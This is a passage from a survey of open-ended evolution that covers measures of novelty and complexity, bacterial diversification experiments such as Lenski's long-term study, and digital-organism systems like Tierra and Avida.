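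Three quantities remain: the activity of new components, the average activity accumulated by the components now present, and the number of different components. A system with no new activity beyond the shadow run's shows no adaptive novelty. If new activity continues, evolution is bounded when the other two quantities stay within limits and unbounded when at least one of them grows without limit.

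Taylor and colleagues summarise the results. Bedau's group found unbounded evolution in the fossil record when they used families of organisms as components. No shadow run exists for the history of life, so they assumed that any family in the record had been well adapted. A system closely modelled on Tierra was classified as bounded. Geb, Channon's simulated world of agents with evolving neural networks, was classified as unbounded, even under a stricter version of the test. But as Geb runs on, it becomes harder to see what new behaviour has evolved, so a system can pass the test without producing visibly new behaviour.

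One problem is that a component gains activity just by persisting, so a single genotype that never changes or dies out can raise the mean indefinitely. Channon therefore replaced the mean with the median, but Dolson and colleagues point out that this still fails if more than half of the components are long-lived and unchanging.

No finite run can prove that a quantity would grow forever. Dolson and colleagues recommend fitting several curves to the data and checking whether the best-fitting one has a ceiling, instead of judging by eye whether a line has levelled off. Ackley's idea of indefinite scalability adds an experimental check. When a measure levels off, the researcher repeatedly enlarges the memory or the population and sees whether the ceiling rises each time.

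### The four MODES measures

Dolson and colleagues see open-endedness as a matter of degree, and designed the MODES toolbox to compare systems rather than classify them. The toolbox first filters the population by labeling every organism at some moment and passing the labels on to descendants. After a set number of generations, it keeps only the original genomes whose lineages have survived. It then reduces each genome to its informative sites, the positions where a change would alter fitness, so that genomes that differ only in useless code count as the same.

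The first of four measures, change, is the number of surviving genomes that were absent from the previous sample. Novelty is the number absent from every earlier sample. Complexity is the largest number of informative sites in any surviving genome. Ecology measures how evenly the population divides among genomes, using the Shannon entropy −Σ*p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of genome *i*.

The following numbers are invented. Genomes A, B and C have 4, 6 and 5 informative sites.

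| Sample | Genomes after filtering (organisms) | Change | Novelty | Complexity | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (8) | – | – | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | A (4), B (4) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | B (8) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | A (4), B (2), C (2) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

In sample 4, mutation has recreated A. This adds to change, because sample 3 did not contain A, but not to novelty, because sample 1 did. If sample 2 had also contained a mutant that had nine informative sites but whose line soon died out, complexity in that sample would have been 9 without the filter.

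Dolson and colleagues tried the measures on two systems they already understood well. The simpler one was a set of NK landscapes, which are fitness functions for strings of *N* bits in which the effect of each bit also depends on *K* of its neighbours. With 20 bits and 200 organisms, the population soon stagnated. Change fell to nearly zero, novelty stopped and complexity reached its maximum of 20. Lengthening the strings to 100 bits only raised that maximum to 100, a limit of the kind that Soros and Stanley's fourth condition rules out. More mutation increased novelty, but novelty still declined over time. Fitness sharing was the only treatment that created several niches and the only one in which ecology exceeded 1. It also lowered complexity, because similar organisms on a fitness peak had to split the reward.

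The other system was Avida, in which digital organisms can earn extra processor time by performing calculations. Without such rewards, complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off as programs became more efficient. With rewards for nine kinds of logical operation, complexity kept rising. But novelty slowly declined in Avida, presumably because useful mutations became harder to find. A single score for open-endedness would have hidden these opposite trends. The graphs of change and novelty were almost identical, which means that the populations rarely went back to earlier genomes.

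### Longer programs without more complexity

The length of a program is a poor measure of its complexity, because much of the code may do nothing. Standish (2003), in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured the complexity of Tierra's programs by estimating how many other programs would behave in the same way. If ω programs of length *L* are equivalent, then complexity is roughly

*C* = *L* − log₃₂ ω,

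because Tierra's language has 32 instructions. Suppose that a program has 80 instructions, of which 20 could be anything without affecting its behaviour. It then has 32²⁰ equivalents and a complexity of 60 instructions. Standish treated two programs as equivalent if they got the same results in paired contests with the other types from the run. Checking every possible program was out of the question, so Standish mostly explored those within two mutations and estimated the rest.

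Each program received processor time in proportion to its length, so longer programs were not at a disadvantage. Programs grew from 80 instructions to 526 by the time the system had executed 1.4 billion instructions. But their complexity did not increase over the whole run of 6 billion instructions. The ancestral program had a complexity of about 70, and none of the 26 distinct types that Standish analysed exceeded it. One late program of 397 instructions had a complexity of only about 34.

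Removing the penalty on length had let programs fill up with junk, while the full penalty had produced very simple ones. Standish (2006) tried intermediate settings in a follow-up, *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*. One run produced a program nearly twice as complex as the ancestor within its first 50 million steps. After 4.1 billion steps, however, only simple types arose. This was a small pilot study without significance tests, so the early peak may have been luck. Standish suggested measuring the ecosystem instead, because the diversity of life on Earth has grown much more clearly over the last 540 million years than the complexity of individual organisms.

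### Three hard cases

A random generator that prints long strings of digits will almost never repeat itself, so it passes any test that requires only novelty. It fails the definition of Hughes and colleagues, which requires output to be both novel and learnable to an observer. The observer soon learns that all digits are equally likely, and from then on later strings are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the generator to an arbitrary new distribution, the output stays surprising but is not learnable, because past strings no longer help the observer predict future ones. Standish's general definition of complexity assigns random strings a value of zero, because a reader would regard them all as the same gibberish.

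López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks*, propose a score, Ω, that excludes both noise and stagnation. For each repeating cycle that a system enters during *T* steps, they multiply the cycle's length by the time spent in it. They then add up the results and divide by *T*². A generator that never falls into a cycle scores zero. A system that spends 1,000 steps in a single cycle of ten states scores 0.01, and the score shrinks towards zero the longer it stays there. A drawback of dividing by *T*² is that the score also tends to zero when new cycles keep appearing but none exceeds some fixed length. On long runs, it therefore favours ever longer cycles over a steady supply of new ones. López-Díaz and colleagues present Ω as a test for one aspect of open-endedness, and note that it does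 not show whether the recurring states are adaptive.

A counter that keeps adding one never repeats, but an observer who works out the rule can predict every later number, so its output is not novel in the sense of Hughes and colleagues. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2017) defines part of a system as showing unbounded evolution if its states or rules go longer without repeating than an equivalent isolated system could. A ten-bit counter fails this test because it returns to zero after 1,024 steps, the longest an isolated system of that size can go without repeating. *PEPA* (2026), which describes a design for an autonomous robot, applies the criterion more loosely and treats an unlimited series of distinct goals with non-repeating trajectories as sufficient. A counter with unlimited memory could meet that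 standard. Adams and colleagues also require innovation as a separate hallmark.

Channon's example of a trivial evolving system is harder to exclude. If selection favours longer strings of bits, longer strings will keep evolving. MODES would register continual novelty. It would also register rising complexity if the researcher tests each site by deleting it, because every deletion shortens the string and lowers fitness. In 2019 Arend Hintze presented a simple program as meeting all the proposed requirements for open-ended evolution, and concluded that researchers should define complexity and diversity properly instead of pursuing open-endedness for its own sake. In *The Importance of Open-Endedness (For the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, Taylor (2020) supported the call for precise definitions but defended pursuing open-endedness for its own sake.

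Whether a system counts as open-ended can also depend on who is observing it. Hughes and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go by playing against itself. Its training is open-ended for an expert, who can be surprised by successive versions and learn from them. It is not open-ended for an oracle that already knows perfect play, because no version would surprise it. For an average player, the training eventually stops being open-ended because the moves become too strange to learn from. This dependence on the observer is useful for judging whether people can still follow the program's strategies, but odd if the aim is to find out whether it is still producing new ones.

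*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the definition but acknowledges that it is subjective. Hughes and colleagues reply that open-endedness can be measured once the observer is fixed. They add that all observers might eventually agree if their predictions approached Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that weighs every computable explanation and favours simple ones. No computer can carry out that method exactly, so the choice of observer still matters in practice.

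### Deciding in advance what can be new

Ackley objected at York that activity statistics require the researcher to choose the components beforehand. If the components are the genotypes of single cells, the statistics cannot detect that groups of cells have begun to reproduce as wholes. MODES is similarly limited because it looks for new genomes within a given genetic language. López-Díaz and colleagues concede that they fix the set of possible states before computing Ω, so their present method would miss evolution that added new variables. *TerraLingua* (2026), which studies a simulated society of language-model agents, extends the objection to most definitions of open-endedness.

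In the definition by Hughes and colleagues, the observer's measure of error restricts what can count as new, because it determines which features matter. The observer is a learner, so it can pick up patterns that nobody listed in advance, but its measure of error must be fixed without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, the observer could ignore the system's products and find endless novelty in its own inventions.

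Ackley proposed simulating something closer to physics and chemistry, then identifying the components by searching at several scales for clumps of matter that stay together. The proposal was not yet a finished measure. In *TerraLingua*, a language model reads the records of a run and describes what happened, without influencing the agents. This method doesn't require a fixed list of components, but the model may miss things its training did not prepare it to recognise.

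Dolson and colleagues accept fixed measures and plan to add more as researchers agree on further signs of open-endedness. Fixed measures are enough to compare two versions of a system or to show that one kind of novelty is continuing. They cannot show that all novelty has stopped, because a population whose genomes have stopped changing may still be changing in a way nobody thought to measure.

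## Experiments with microbes as the biological yardstick

Bacteria resemble artificial agents in some useful ways. Each cell has a single parent, and researchers can start a population from one ancestor. They can also freeze samples and revive them years later, much as an engineer restores an old version of a program. Experiments can run for thousands of generations, long enough to check whether a split into separate niches lasts.

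### Still and shaken vials

In 1998 Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano tested whether a population needs vacant niches to diversify. They put *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a common bacterium, into small vials of nutrient broth, starting each population from a single type called "smooth" after the look of its colonies. They left some vials still and shook the others, which removed the differences between the surface of the broth and its depths.

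The still vials held several types of colony within three days and stayed diverse for the ten days of the experiment. Smooth cells lived in the liquid. "Wrinkly spreaders" stuck together in a mat at the surface, where they could get oxygen and food. *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations*, a later review, reports that "fuzzy spreaders" form rafts at the surface, which collapse and then form again, although they had seemed to live at the bottom. The shaken vials produced no new types of colony.

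Rainey and Travisano tested whether the variety in the still vials would last or give way to a single type. They let ten populations diversify for a week, then used a sample of each to start two new ones. Over the next two weeks, the populations in still vials remained diverse, while those in shaken vials quickly lost their diversity. When they moved shaken populations back to still vials, diversity returned. The types therefore lasted only while the vial provided their niches.

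Rainey and Travisano also mixed the types in pairs, at a ratio of about one to a hundred, and measured which grew faster over a week. The rare type grew faster in five of the six combinations. Smooth cells and wrinkly spreaders could each invade the other, as could smooth cells and fuzzy spreaders, so these pairs met branching theory's condition for coexistence. Fuzzy spreaders could not invade wrinkly spreaders, and their survival in the vial seems to depend on the balance between the other two types. Wrinkly spreaders are at a disadvantage when common because their mat sinks when it becomes too heavy.

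The bacteria helped create these niches. According to *New Insights into the Effects of Several Environmental Parameters*, the early colonists produce the oxygen gradient that later makes the surface a better place to live.

Microbes do not always diversify to the same degree in still vials. Kassen, Llewellyn and Rainey (2004) found in *Ecological constraints on diversification in a model adaptive radiation* that *Pseudomonas* diversified most when nutrient supply and disturbance rate were both intermediate. In a yeast experiment reviewed in *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, only about 10 per cent of 1,000 unshaken populations evolved stable coexisting types, one attached to the chamber wall and the other at the bottom.

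The presence of other species can also hinder diversification. *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* (2025) describes an eight-week experiment in which *Pseudomonas* diversified in every replicate. The gut bacterium *E. coli* diversified when it grew alone, but not when it shared a vial with *Pseudomonas*.

### Twelve flasks with one limiting sugar

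Richard Lenski's long-term experiment offered far fewer niches. In 1988 he founded twelve nearly identical populations of *E. coli* in well-mixed flasks. Almost every day since, researchers have moved 1 per cent of each culture into fresh medium, where the cells multiply a hundredfold until the glucose runs out. The cells go through about 6.6 generations a day and reach about 500 million in each flask. Barrick (2025), in *LTEE Updates*, reports that the team restarted the experiment at 82,000 generations in September 2025, after moving it back to Michigan, and froze the samples for generation 82,500 that November.

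Lenski (2023), in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, explains that he designed the experiment to prevent different types from coexisting, because fitness is harder to measure when it depends on how common a type is. Glucose was the only limiting food, and Lenski kept it scarce so that the cells would be few and their waste products dilute.

The populations have kept adapting to these constant conditions. In the first 2,000 generations, they averaged about 3.7 selective sweeps each. The team later predicted that fitness would never stop rising, and *Constant Evolution* (Williams, 2015) reports that it was still rising 10,000 generations after that prediction. Sweeps probably still occur. When the laboratory manager Alexa Morton plated one population at generation 80,000, she found one red colony among about a hundred white ones. About half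 the colonies were red by generation 80,500, and all 54 were red at generation 80,767. The colour does not affect fitness in the flasks, so Morton inferred that it had spread along with a beneficial mutation.

Rising fitness alone would not satisfy the stricter definitions of open-ended evolution, because bacteria could keep getting better at using the same sugar. But some of the populations also split. *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* reports that researchers discovered this by accident in one population when they noticed that some cells formed large colonies and others small ones.

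Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues, in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* (2023), explain how two such types could coexist for more than 14,000 generations. Cells that grow faster on glucose excrete more acetate, but they take longer to start eating it once the glucose is gone. A slower-growing type that switches quickly can therefore live on the acetate the faster type leaves behind. *Can You Sequence Ecology?* reports a separate experiment in which researchers supplied both glucose and acetate from the start. All ten populations split into fast and slow switchers, and either type could invade the other when rare.

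If the niche exists independently of the lineage that fills it, a new type should evolve when the old one is gone. Ascensao, Denk and colleagues tested this in 2024 (summarised on the Long-Term Evolution Experiment website). They isolated one of the two coexisting types and let it evolve alone. It consistently split in two again, even though some samples were taken more than 30,000 generations apart. The new type shared several growth traits with the one it replaced, but the new pair differed from the old pair in how its members survived after the food ran out.

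### How often lasting types appeared

Benjamin Good and colleagues (2017) looked for splits in all twelve populations by sequencing the frozen samples. *New discovery challenges long-held evolutionary theory* (2017) reports that they tracked more than 33,000 mutations over about 60,000 generations. They found lasting coexistence in nine populations, and some groups persisted together for more than 10,000 generations.

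Sequencing a mixed sample shows how common each mutation is, but not which mutations occur together in the same cells. Li and Barton (2024), in *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, infer this from how mutation frequencies change over time. Mutations that rise and fall together probably belong to the same group, and those that move in opposite directions probably belong to competing groups. They also point out that groups can coexist for a long time simply because each keeps gaining beneficial mutations. The count of nine populations therefore does not prove that all nine had separate niches. Invasion experiments provide more direct evidence.

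Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, measured how fitness changes with frequency at the start of such a process. Existing laboratory strains, each carrying one or two of five beneficial mutations from the early generations, competed at starting shares of about 1, 20, 80 and 99 per cent. Fitness depended on frequency in about 80 per cent of the pairs, and a strain's advantage usually shrank as the strain became more common.

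Part of the reason is that a fast-growing majority uses up the glucose sooner. Suppose a population grows a hundredfold before the food runs out, and a mutant grows 10 per cent faster than its rival but needs the same amount of glucose per cell. While the mutant is rare, the ratio of mutants to rivals rises each day by a factor of 100^0.1, or about 1.58. When the mutant is common, the growing period is shorter and the factor falls to 100^(1 − 1/1.1), or about 1.52, so the mutant still wins, but more slowly. For both strains to survive, the advantage has to reverse once the mutant is common. Ascensao and colleagues saw this reversal in at least two pairs and concluded that some other interaction must have caused it.

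A microbial population can take a long time to split into coexisting groups. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* found no such groups in several species grown in well-mixed flasks for up to about 3,000 generations. It also notes that new groups took about 16,000 generations on average to emerge in Lenski's experiment, so a short run with a single winner is weak evidence that no split will ever occur.

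A split can also end, as Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick (2015) showed in *Adaptation, clonal interference, and frequency-dependent interactions*. Two groups coexisted for more than 6,000 generations, each with an advantage when rare, until one accumulated so many beneficial mutations that the other died out.

*Ecological diversification in rapidly evolving populations* (Wong and Good, 2026) shows mathematically why general improvement can stop a new type from becoming established. In the model, cells compete for two resources while acquiring mutations that help whichever resource they eat. In a large population, the residents improve so fast that a newcomer with a different diet usually falls behind while it is still rare. It succeeds only if it arises in an exceptionally fit lineage or soon gains further beneficial mutations. The population ends up with a few diets, each of which can last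 for thousands of generations while the strains with that diet keep changing.

### A new food after 31,000 generations

Lenski's medium also contains citrate, which helps the cells take up iron. *E. coli* normally cannot eat citrate when oxygen is present. Blount, Borland and Lenski reported in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008) that one population had evolved this ability after about 31,000 generations. A duplicated stretch of DNA had switched on a transporter gene that the cells already carried but did not use. The benefit depended at least partly on earlier mutations that had made the lineage better at using acetate. None of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability by generation 75,000.

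*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) describes how the citrate eaters became dominant and then diversified. They did not eliminate the cells that could not eat citrate. Turner, Blount and colleagues found in 2023 that the citrate eaters released succinate, fumarate and malate into the medium, and that both groups evolved to feed on these substances. The ecosystem had gone from one limiting resource to at least five. This was innovation by the standard of Banzhaf and colleagues, because a model of competition for glucose would need new resources and relationships to describe it.

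The group that could not eat citrate survived as a minority for more than 10,000 generations and then disappeared. Lenski's team restarted 20 populations from each of two earlier samples, but none of the 40 repeated the extinction. Lenski suspects an accident, such as impure water or soap left in a flask.

Supplying one simple food did not always leave only one type of bacterium. In the mathematical models, the number of types that can coexist depends on how many features of the environment respond to the population. Lenski tried to limit the environment to one such feature, but the bacteria added more by releasing waste that other bacteria could eat. For artificial agents too, the number of tasks or rewards that a designer provides may be a poor guide to how many niches eventually form.

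### How artificial populations differ

| | Bacteria in these experiments | Artificial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation | Random noise, or changes proposed by an engineer or a language model |
| Fidelity of copying | About 7.5 accumulated mutations in the first 2,000 generations of Lenski's experiment | Exact, unless someone builds in changes |
| Exchange of parts | None in Lenski's flasks; gene transfer in the gut | Merged weights, training on another model's output, borrowed prompts and code |
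| Generation time | About 3.6 hours on average in Lenski's flasks | From a fraction of a second for a small program to months for a large model |
| Environment | A few supplied foods and many possible waste products | The tasks, payments and shared resources that agents can reach |
| Selection | Competition between cells | Often a score, sometimes customers or competition for memory |

An engineer or a language model can make a large change in one step, which helps a population reach niches that small mutations would miss. But a single language model may keep proposing the same few structures, as Gurkan and colleagues found, and that hinders diversification. The citrate-eating bacteria arose from random mutation in a huge population over many years. A more directed source of variation might have produced them sooner or not at all.

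Exact copying helps an existing specialist to last, because its descendants keep its specialized traits. It also means that new types appear only if something else introduces changes. Bacteria can evolve a higher mutation rate, as in the population where Morton saw the red colonies, which has a defect that raises the rate. The designers of artificial populations usually fix that rate. Software has another advantage, because a developer can use stored copies to restore a type that an accident has wiped out.

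Exchanging parts between lineages could help preserve diversity, because a useful component can spread without one lineage replacing the others, but repeated mixing can also erase the differences between lineages. *Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain diversity in the mammalian gut* followed *E. coli* that colonised mice. In mice with no resident *E. coli* strain, the newcomers split into types that lasted for more than 6,000 generations. In mice with a resident strain, the newcomers acquired genes from other bacteria and went through repeated selective sweeps instead. The resident strain may also have occupied the niches, as *Pseudomonas* may have done in the experiment with two species, so the result does not show that gene transfer prevented the split.

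Short generations favour diversification because they give rare mutations and slow-forming niches more chances to appear. In Lenski's experiment, 16,000 generations take about six and a half years. Small programs can reach that number much sooner, but a company that releases one model a year cannot. Pilgrim and colleagues ran their market for 25 rounds with twenty agents. Large changes between generations may make up for some of the difference, but with so few agents, a promising new type can easily disappear by chance.

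The environment probably matters most, because the splits in Lenski's flasks depended on cells using what other cells had released. Agents that a program scores separately cannot use each other's output in this way. Isolation may also change what organisms release. Van Raay, Stolyar and colleagues (2021) grew bacteria from Lenski's experiment in droplets, each with its own food supply. The bacteria evolved to take up glucose more slowly and released less carbon as waste, leaving less for any other type to live on. Agents that share an environment have more opportunities, since one agent's text, code or mistakes can give another agent something to work on. A language model may also have abilities that a change of prompt can bring out, much as the ancestral *E. coli* carried a transporter that it did not use.

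In Lenski's experiment, people control the food and the timing, but they do not choose which cells survive. The daily transfer discards 99 per cent of the cells without regard to type. A developer who ranks all agents by the same score and copies the best makes it much harder for several types to last, because being rare brings no advantage. The developer could instead reserve places for agents that do different things, to preserve types that would lose in open competition.

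## Experiments with programs that copy themselves

Digital organisms are the artificial agents most like Lenski's bacteria, because they compete without anyone choosing which of them to copy. The experimenter can also switch mutation off, which nobody can do with bacteria, to see whether the existing types stay in balance.

### How Tierra works

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes it as a simulated computer whose memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies its own stretch of memory, which other programs can read and run but cannot write to. To reproduce, a program requests a second stretch, copies its instructions into it one at a time, and releases the result as an independent program with its own simulated processor.

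The programs take turns to run, each for a short slice of time. When the memory is about 80 per cent full, Tierra starts to delete programs from the head of a queue. New programs join at the back, and those that make errors move forward, so old and faulty programs are usually deleted first.

Mutations have three sources. Tierra flips a random bit somewhere in memory for about every 10,000 instructions the programs execute. It also flips one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions they copy, so roughly 3 to 8 per cent of copies of an 80-instruction program contain a copying error. Finally, instructions occasionally give a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

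In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks the program. Ray reduced this problem in Tierra by using a language of only 32 instructions and having jumps specify a short pattern instead of the usual exact address. The processor continues from the nearest code that carries the complementary pattern, which may be inside another program.

Ray wrote the first program by hand. It had 80 instructions and could only copy itself. The programs ran on the simulated computer, partly so that none could spread to real machines like a virus.

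### From shorter programs to parasites on parasites

In the runs whose ecology Ray studied most closely, selection favoured short programs because every program got an equal slice of time. The shortest program that evolved had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor steps to copy itself, compared with 839 for the ancestor.

A program can also become shorter by using another program's code. In one case, a single mutation changed the pattern that marked the start of the ancestor's copying code into the pattern that marked the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced an offspring with only the first 45, which left out the copying code. This offspring was a parasite. It could not reproduce alone, but near an intact program, its jump to the missing code landed in the neighbour's copying code, which then copied the parasite. Such parasites usually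 appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

The parasites harmed their hosts only by competing with them. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying code within reach. Their jumps failed, these errors moved them up the queue for deletion, and the hosts recovered. The parasites' niche therefore depended on another type, as did the niche of the bacteria that live on acetate in Lenski's flasks.

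Some 79-instruction programs were resistant to the 45-instruction parasite. When Ray placed the parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out, although it could coexist indefinitely with the ancestor. Later, a 51-instruction parasite evolved and could live off one of these resistant programs. Ray tested fourteen other parasites of the same length against that program, and none could live off it.

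Hyper-parasites, which exploit parasites, also evolved. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code put the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor. From then on, the parasite's processor copied the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction.

The remaining programs were close relatives. A 61-instruction type evolved among them that could copy itself only next to similar programs, because its jump back to the start worked only if a neighbour caught it and passed it on. Programs of 27 instructions then invaded by sitting between such neighbours and capturing the jumps. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions. Ray had designed only the ability to copy, and the niches came from the other programs.

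Ray also tested whether parasites help preserve variety among their hosts. With mutation switched off, a community of 20 host types of different lengths shrank to the eight shortest within 30 million instructions. When he repeated the experiment with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 types remained, including the parasite.

The comparison covered only two communities, and program length is only a rough guide to niches. In separate contests, programs of 79 and 80 instructions persisted together simply because they were so evenly matched. A program of 93 instructions lost to one of 79, but died out only after about six million instructions had been executed. The parasite's effect is still striking, because Ray counted the types after about five times as many instructions.

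### Avida and rewards that run out

Avida, which researchers at Caltech created in 1993, gives each program its own memory and processor. The population has a fixed size, and in the experiments for Chow's *Speciation in Digital Organisms* (2005), each new program replaced a randomly chosen one. A program gets extra processor time, and can therefore copy itself sooner, if it reads in binary numbers and writes out the correct result of a logic operation such as AND or XOR (Chow, 2005).

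The programs have only one built-in logic operation, NAND, and must build the others from it. Adami notes in *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* that a skilled programmer needs at least 19 lines of Avida code for XOR. Somewhat shorter solutions have evolved.

In Avida's first years, researchers ran it as a world with a single niche. A program received the same reward for a task no matter how many others performed it, so performing a rare task gave no advantage. Fitness rose in steps as one improved program after another took over, much as it did early in Lenski's experiment.

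To create more niches, experimenters linked each task to an imaginary resource. In each unit of time, a fixed amount flows in and 1 per cent of the stock drains away. Programs use some of the resource whenever they perform the task, and their reward depends on how much is left. If the inflow is 10 units and nobody performs the task, the stock settles at 1,000, where the drain equals the inflow. If many programs perform it, the stock stays far lower and each program gets a small reward. Programs therefore gain more from a task when fewer others perform it, which is negative frequency dependence, without a rule that favours rare types.

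In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), Chow, Wilke and colleagues credit this arrangement to Tim Cooper and Charles Ofria, whose 2002 conference paper described the evolution of stable ecosystems in Avida. Chow and colleagues used the arrangement to measure how the supply of resources affects the number of coexisting types.

The researchers provided nine tasks, each with its own resource, and kept each population at 3,000 programs of 100 instructions. Each copy contained 0.5 errors on average, so about 60 per cent of copies were exact. They varied the inflow of each resource from 0.1 to 100,000 units per update (the time in which the average program executes 30 instructions). At each inflow rate, they ran 25 populations for 400,000 updates, starting each population from a program that could perform none of the tasks.

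The number of types was highest at intermediate supply rates. It averaged about 3.5 at an inflow of 10 units and three at 100 and 1,000, and no population had more than six. At the lowest rate, a new task brought in too little extra processor time to make up for the time it took, so programs ran on the basic allowance that they all received.

At the highest supply rate, a single fast-growing type dominated. Avida limits how much of a resource a program can absorb, so when the supply is large enough, programs gain as much from a common task as from a rare one. Specialists in difficult tasks then have no advantage to make up for their extra work. Introducing types that had evolved at other supply rates did not substantially change the pattern, which suggests that abundance stops specialists from both evolving and persisting.

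Chow and colleagues counted types by grouping programs according to their ancestry. They chose the threshold for grouping so that 75 per cent of populations with unlimited resources would count as a single type, so the finding of one type under unlimited resources is partly built into the measure.

A separate test gives better evidence that the types occupied different niches. The researchers took a community of six types, switched off mutation, and made each type rare in turn. Every time, the rare type increased and the community returned to the same proportions.

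When Chow doubled the length of the runs, the average stayed at about 3.5 types, even though there were nine resources. Types often used several resources and shared the easy ones, which left fewer opportunities for new types. Code for NOT is easy to evolve, while code for EQUALS is much harder and usually evolves only when the reward is very high. An unused resource may take more time to exploit than the reward is worth, so it isn't necessarily a niche.

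Researchers disagree about how scarce resources affect the number of types. The simulations in *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* also produced close to one type when resources were abundant, but the number increased as supply fell, without the decline that Chow and colleagues found.

### Different outcomes in identical worlds

Separate populations can also evolve into different niches in identical environments. In *Bifurcation into functional niches in adaptation*, White and Adami (2004) let 501 populations of digital organisms evolve in the same environment. Some evolved into programs that copied themselves quickly, and others into complex programs that reproduced more slowly but exploited more of the environment. The populations diverged early and permanently in fitness, program length and copying time. The experiment shows that early chance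 events can determine which niche a population enters. Because the divergence was between populations, it does not show whether both types could last in the same population, or whether that would require limited resources.

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) added parasites to Avida in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*. Hosts that evolved with parasites came to perform more complex tasks than hosts that evolved without them. The parasite population kept some of the means of infecting earlier hosts, so hosts gained little by returning to an old defence and escaped by performing ever more complex tasks. These results concern complexity, and Ray's experiment with twenty hosts tests more directly whether parasites keep several types alive.

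### Copying that arises from random code

Ray and Chow started with a program that could already copy itself. In 2024 Agüera y Arcas and colleagues showed that self-copying can arise from random code. They repeatedly let pairs of random programs run together and change each other. Programs that could copy themselves eventually appeared and spread, although the researchers had set no goal for them.

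In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added problems for the programs to solve. They filled a grid with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes, written in the machine code of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. When two programs interact, the system joins them end to end, runs the combined code for up to 512 instructions and splits it again. A program copies itself by overwriting its partner with its own code. Each program also has a 1 in 64 chance per round of a mutation that replaces one byte at random.

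Before an interaction, the system asks the first program to calculate a polynomial, such as *n*² + *n*, for three values of *n*. If it fails, the interaction goes ahead with a probability of only 0.3. If it succeeds, the probability is

*p* = 1 − 0.3*k*/512,

where *k* is the average number of steps it used. A correct program that takes 128 steps therefore interacts about 92 per cent of the time. Solving the problem gives a program more chances to copy itself, but it still needs working copying code to use them.

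The first successful copiers used pairs of instructions that each moved two bytes. They needed all 32 bytes for copying, so as they spread, they displaced programs that could solve problems. Copiers that used a single instruction to copy a whole block later took over. They could copy themselves with as few as four bytes, and the remaining space gradually filled with code for calculating polynomials.

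The shorter copying code also survived mutation better, and it eventually took over even without problems to solve, though problems made this happen much faster. When Cicala and colleagues disabled the block-copying instruction, the programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. The loop consistently took over when there were problems to solve, but without them it had not fully taken over after ten million rounds. In some runs, programs also evolved to stop early during the test but not while copying.

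Cicala and colleagues divided the grid into 32 areas, each with its own polynomial. In doing so they created protected niches, because success at one problem gives a program no direct advantage in an area that rewards a different problem. In 5 per cent of cases, a program's partner could come from anywhere in the grid, so code could move between areas.

Without this small amount of exchange, the populations solved nothing more complex than linear expressions such as 2*n*. They also did worse on harder problems when half of all pairings could cross between areas, presumably because programs from other areas kept overwriting local solutions. The researchers then gave the whole grid to one problem at a time. Each problem had 32 times as many programs working on it, but these populations solved at most 15 of the 32 problems. Giving partial credit for answers that were nearly right did not help.

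Solving easier problems helped populations solve harder ones, but not always in the obvious order. Cicala and colleagues tested two schedules in which the whole population moved from one problem to the next. One began with *n*, *n*² and *n*³. The other began with 2*n*, *n*² + *n* and 2*n*² + *n*, following a common line of descent from the divided grid, and did markedly better on quadratic and cubic problems. The lineage records show which area last supplied a population with material, but not which part of the code came from there. Even so, this experiment confirms that the sequence of problems was useful.

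### Self-copying neural networks

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. In *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026) gave every cell its own tiny neural network to calculate its next state. A network spread when a neighbouring cell took a copy of it. In the long runs, each of a network's 40 connection weights had a 2 per cent chance of changing during copying, so about 55 per cent of copies differed from their parent. The only selection was for survival, and a cell died if its network's output fell below a threshold.

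The main comparison was between runs with no limit on lifespan and runs in which every cell had to die after four or eight generations, which kept freeing space for new copies. Jain and colleagues describe two sets of runs that differed only in this limit. With a limit of four generations, lineages remained diverse for all 1,000 generations. Without a limit, the grid filled up, few cells died, and the number of distinct networks rose and then fell as stable colonies formed.

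Forced death does not always preserve variety. In four of the 24 long-run settings, all the cells died within a few dozen generations. All four combined the four-generation limit with a 50 per cent chance per generation that a cell would take a mutated copy of a neighbour's network, so working networks rarely lasted long enough to spread.

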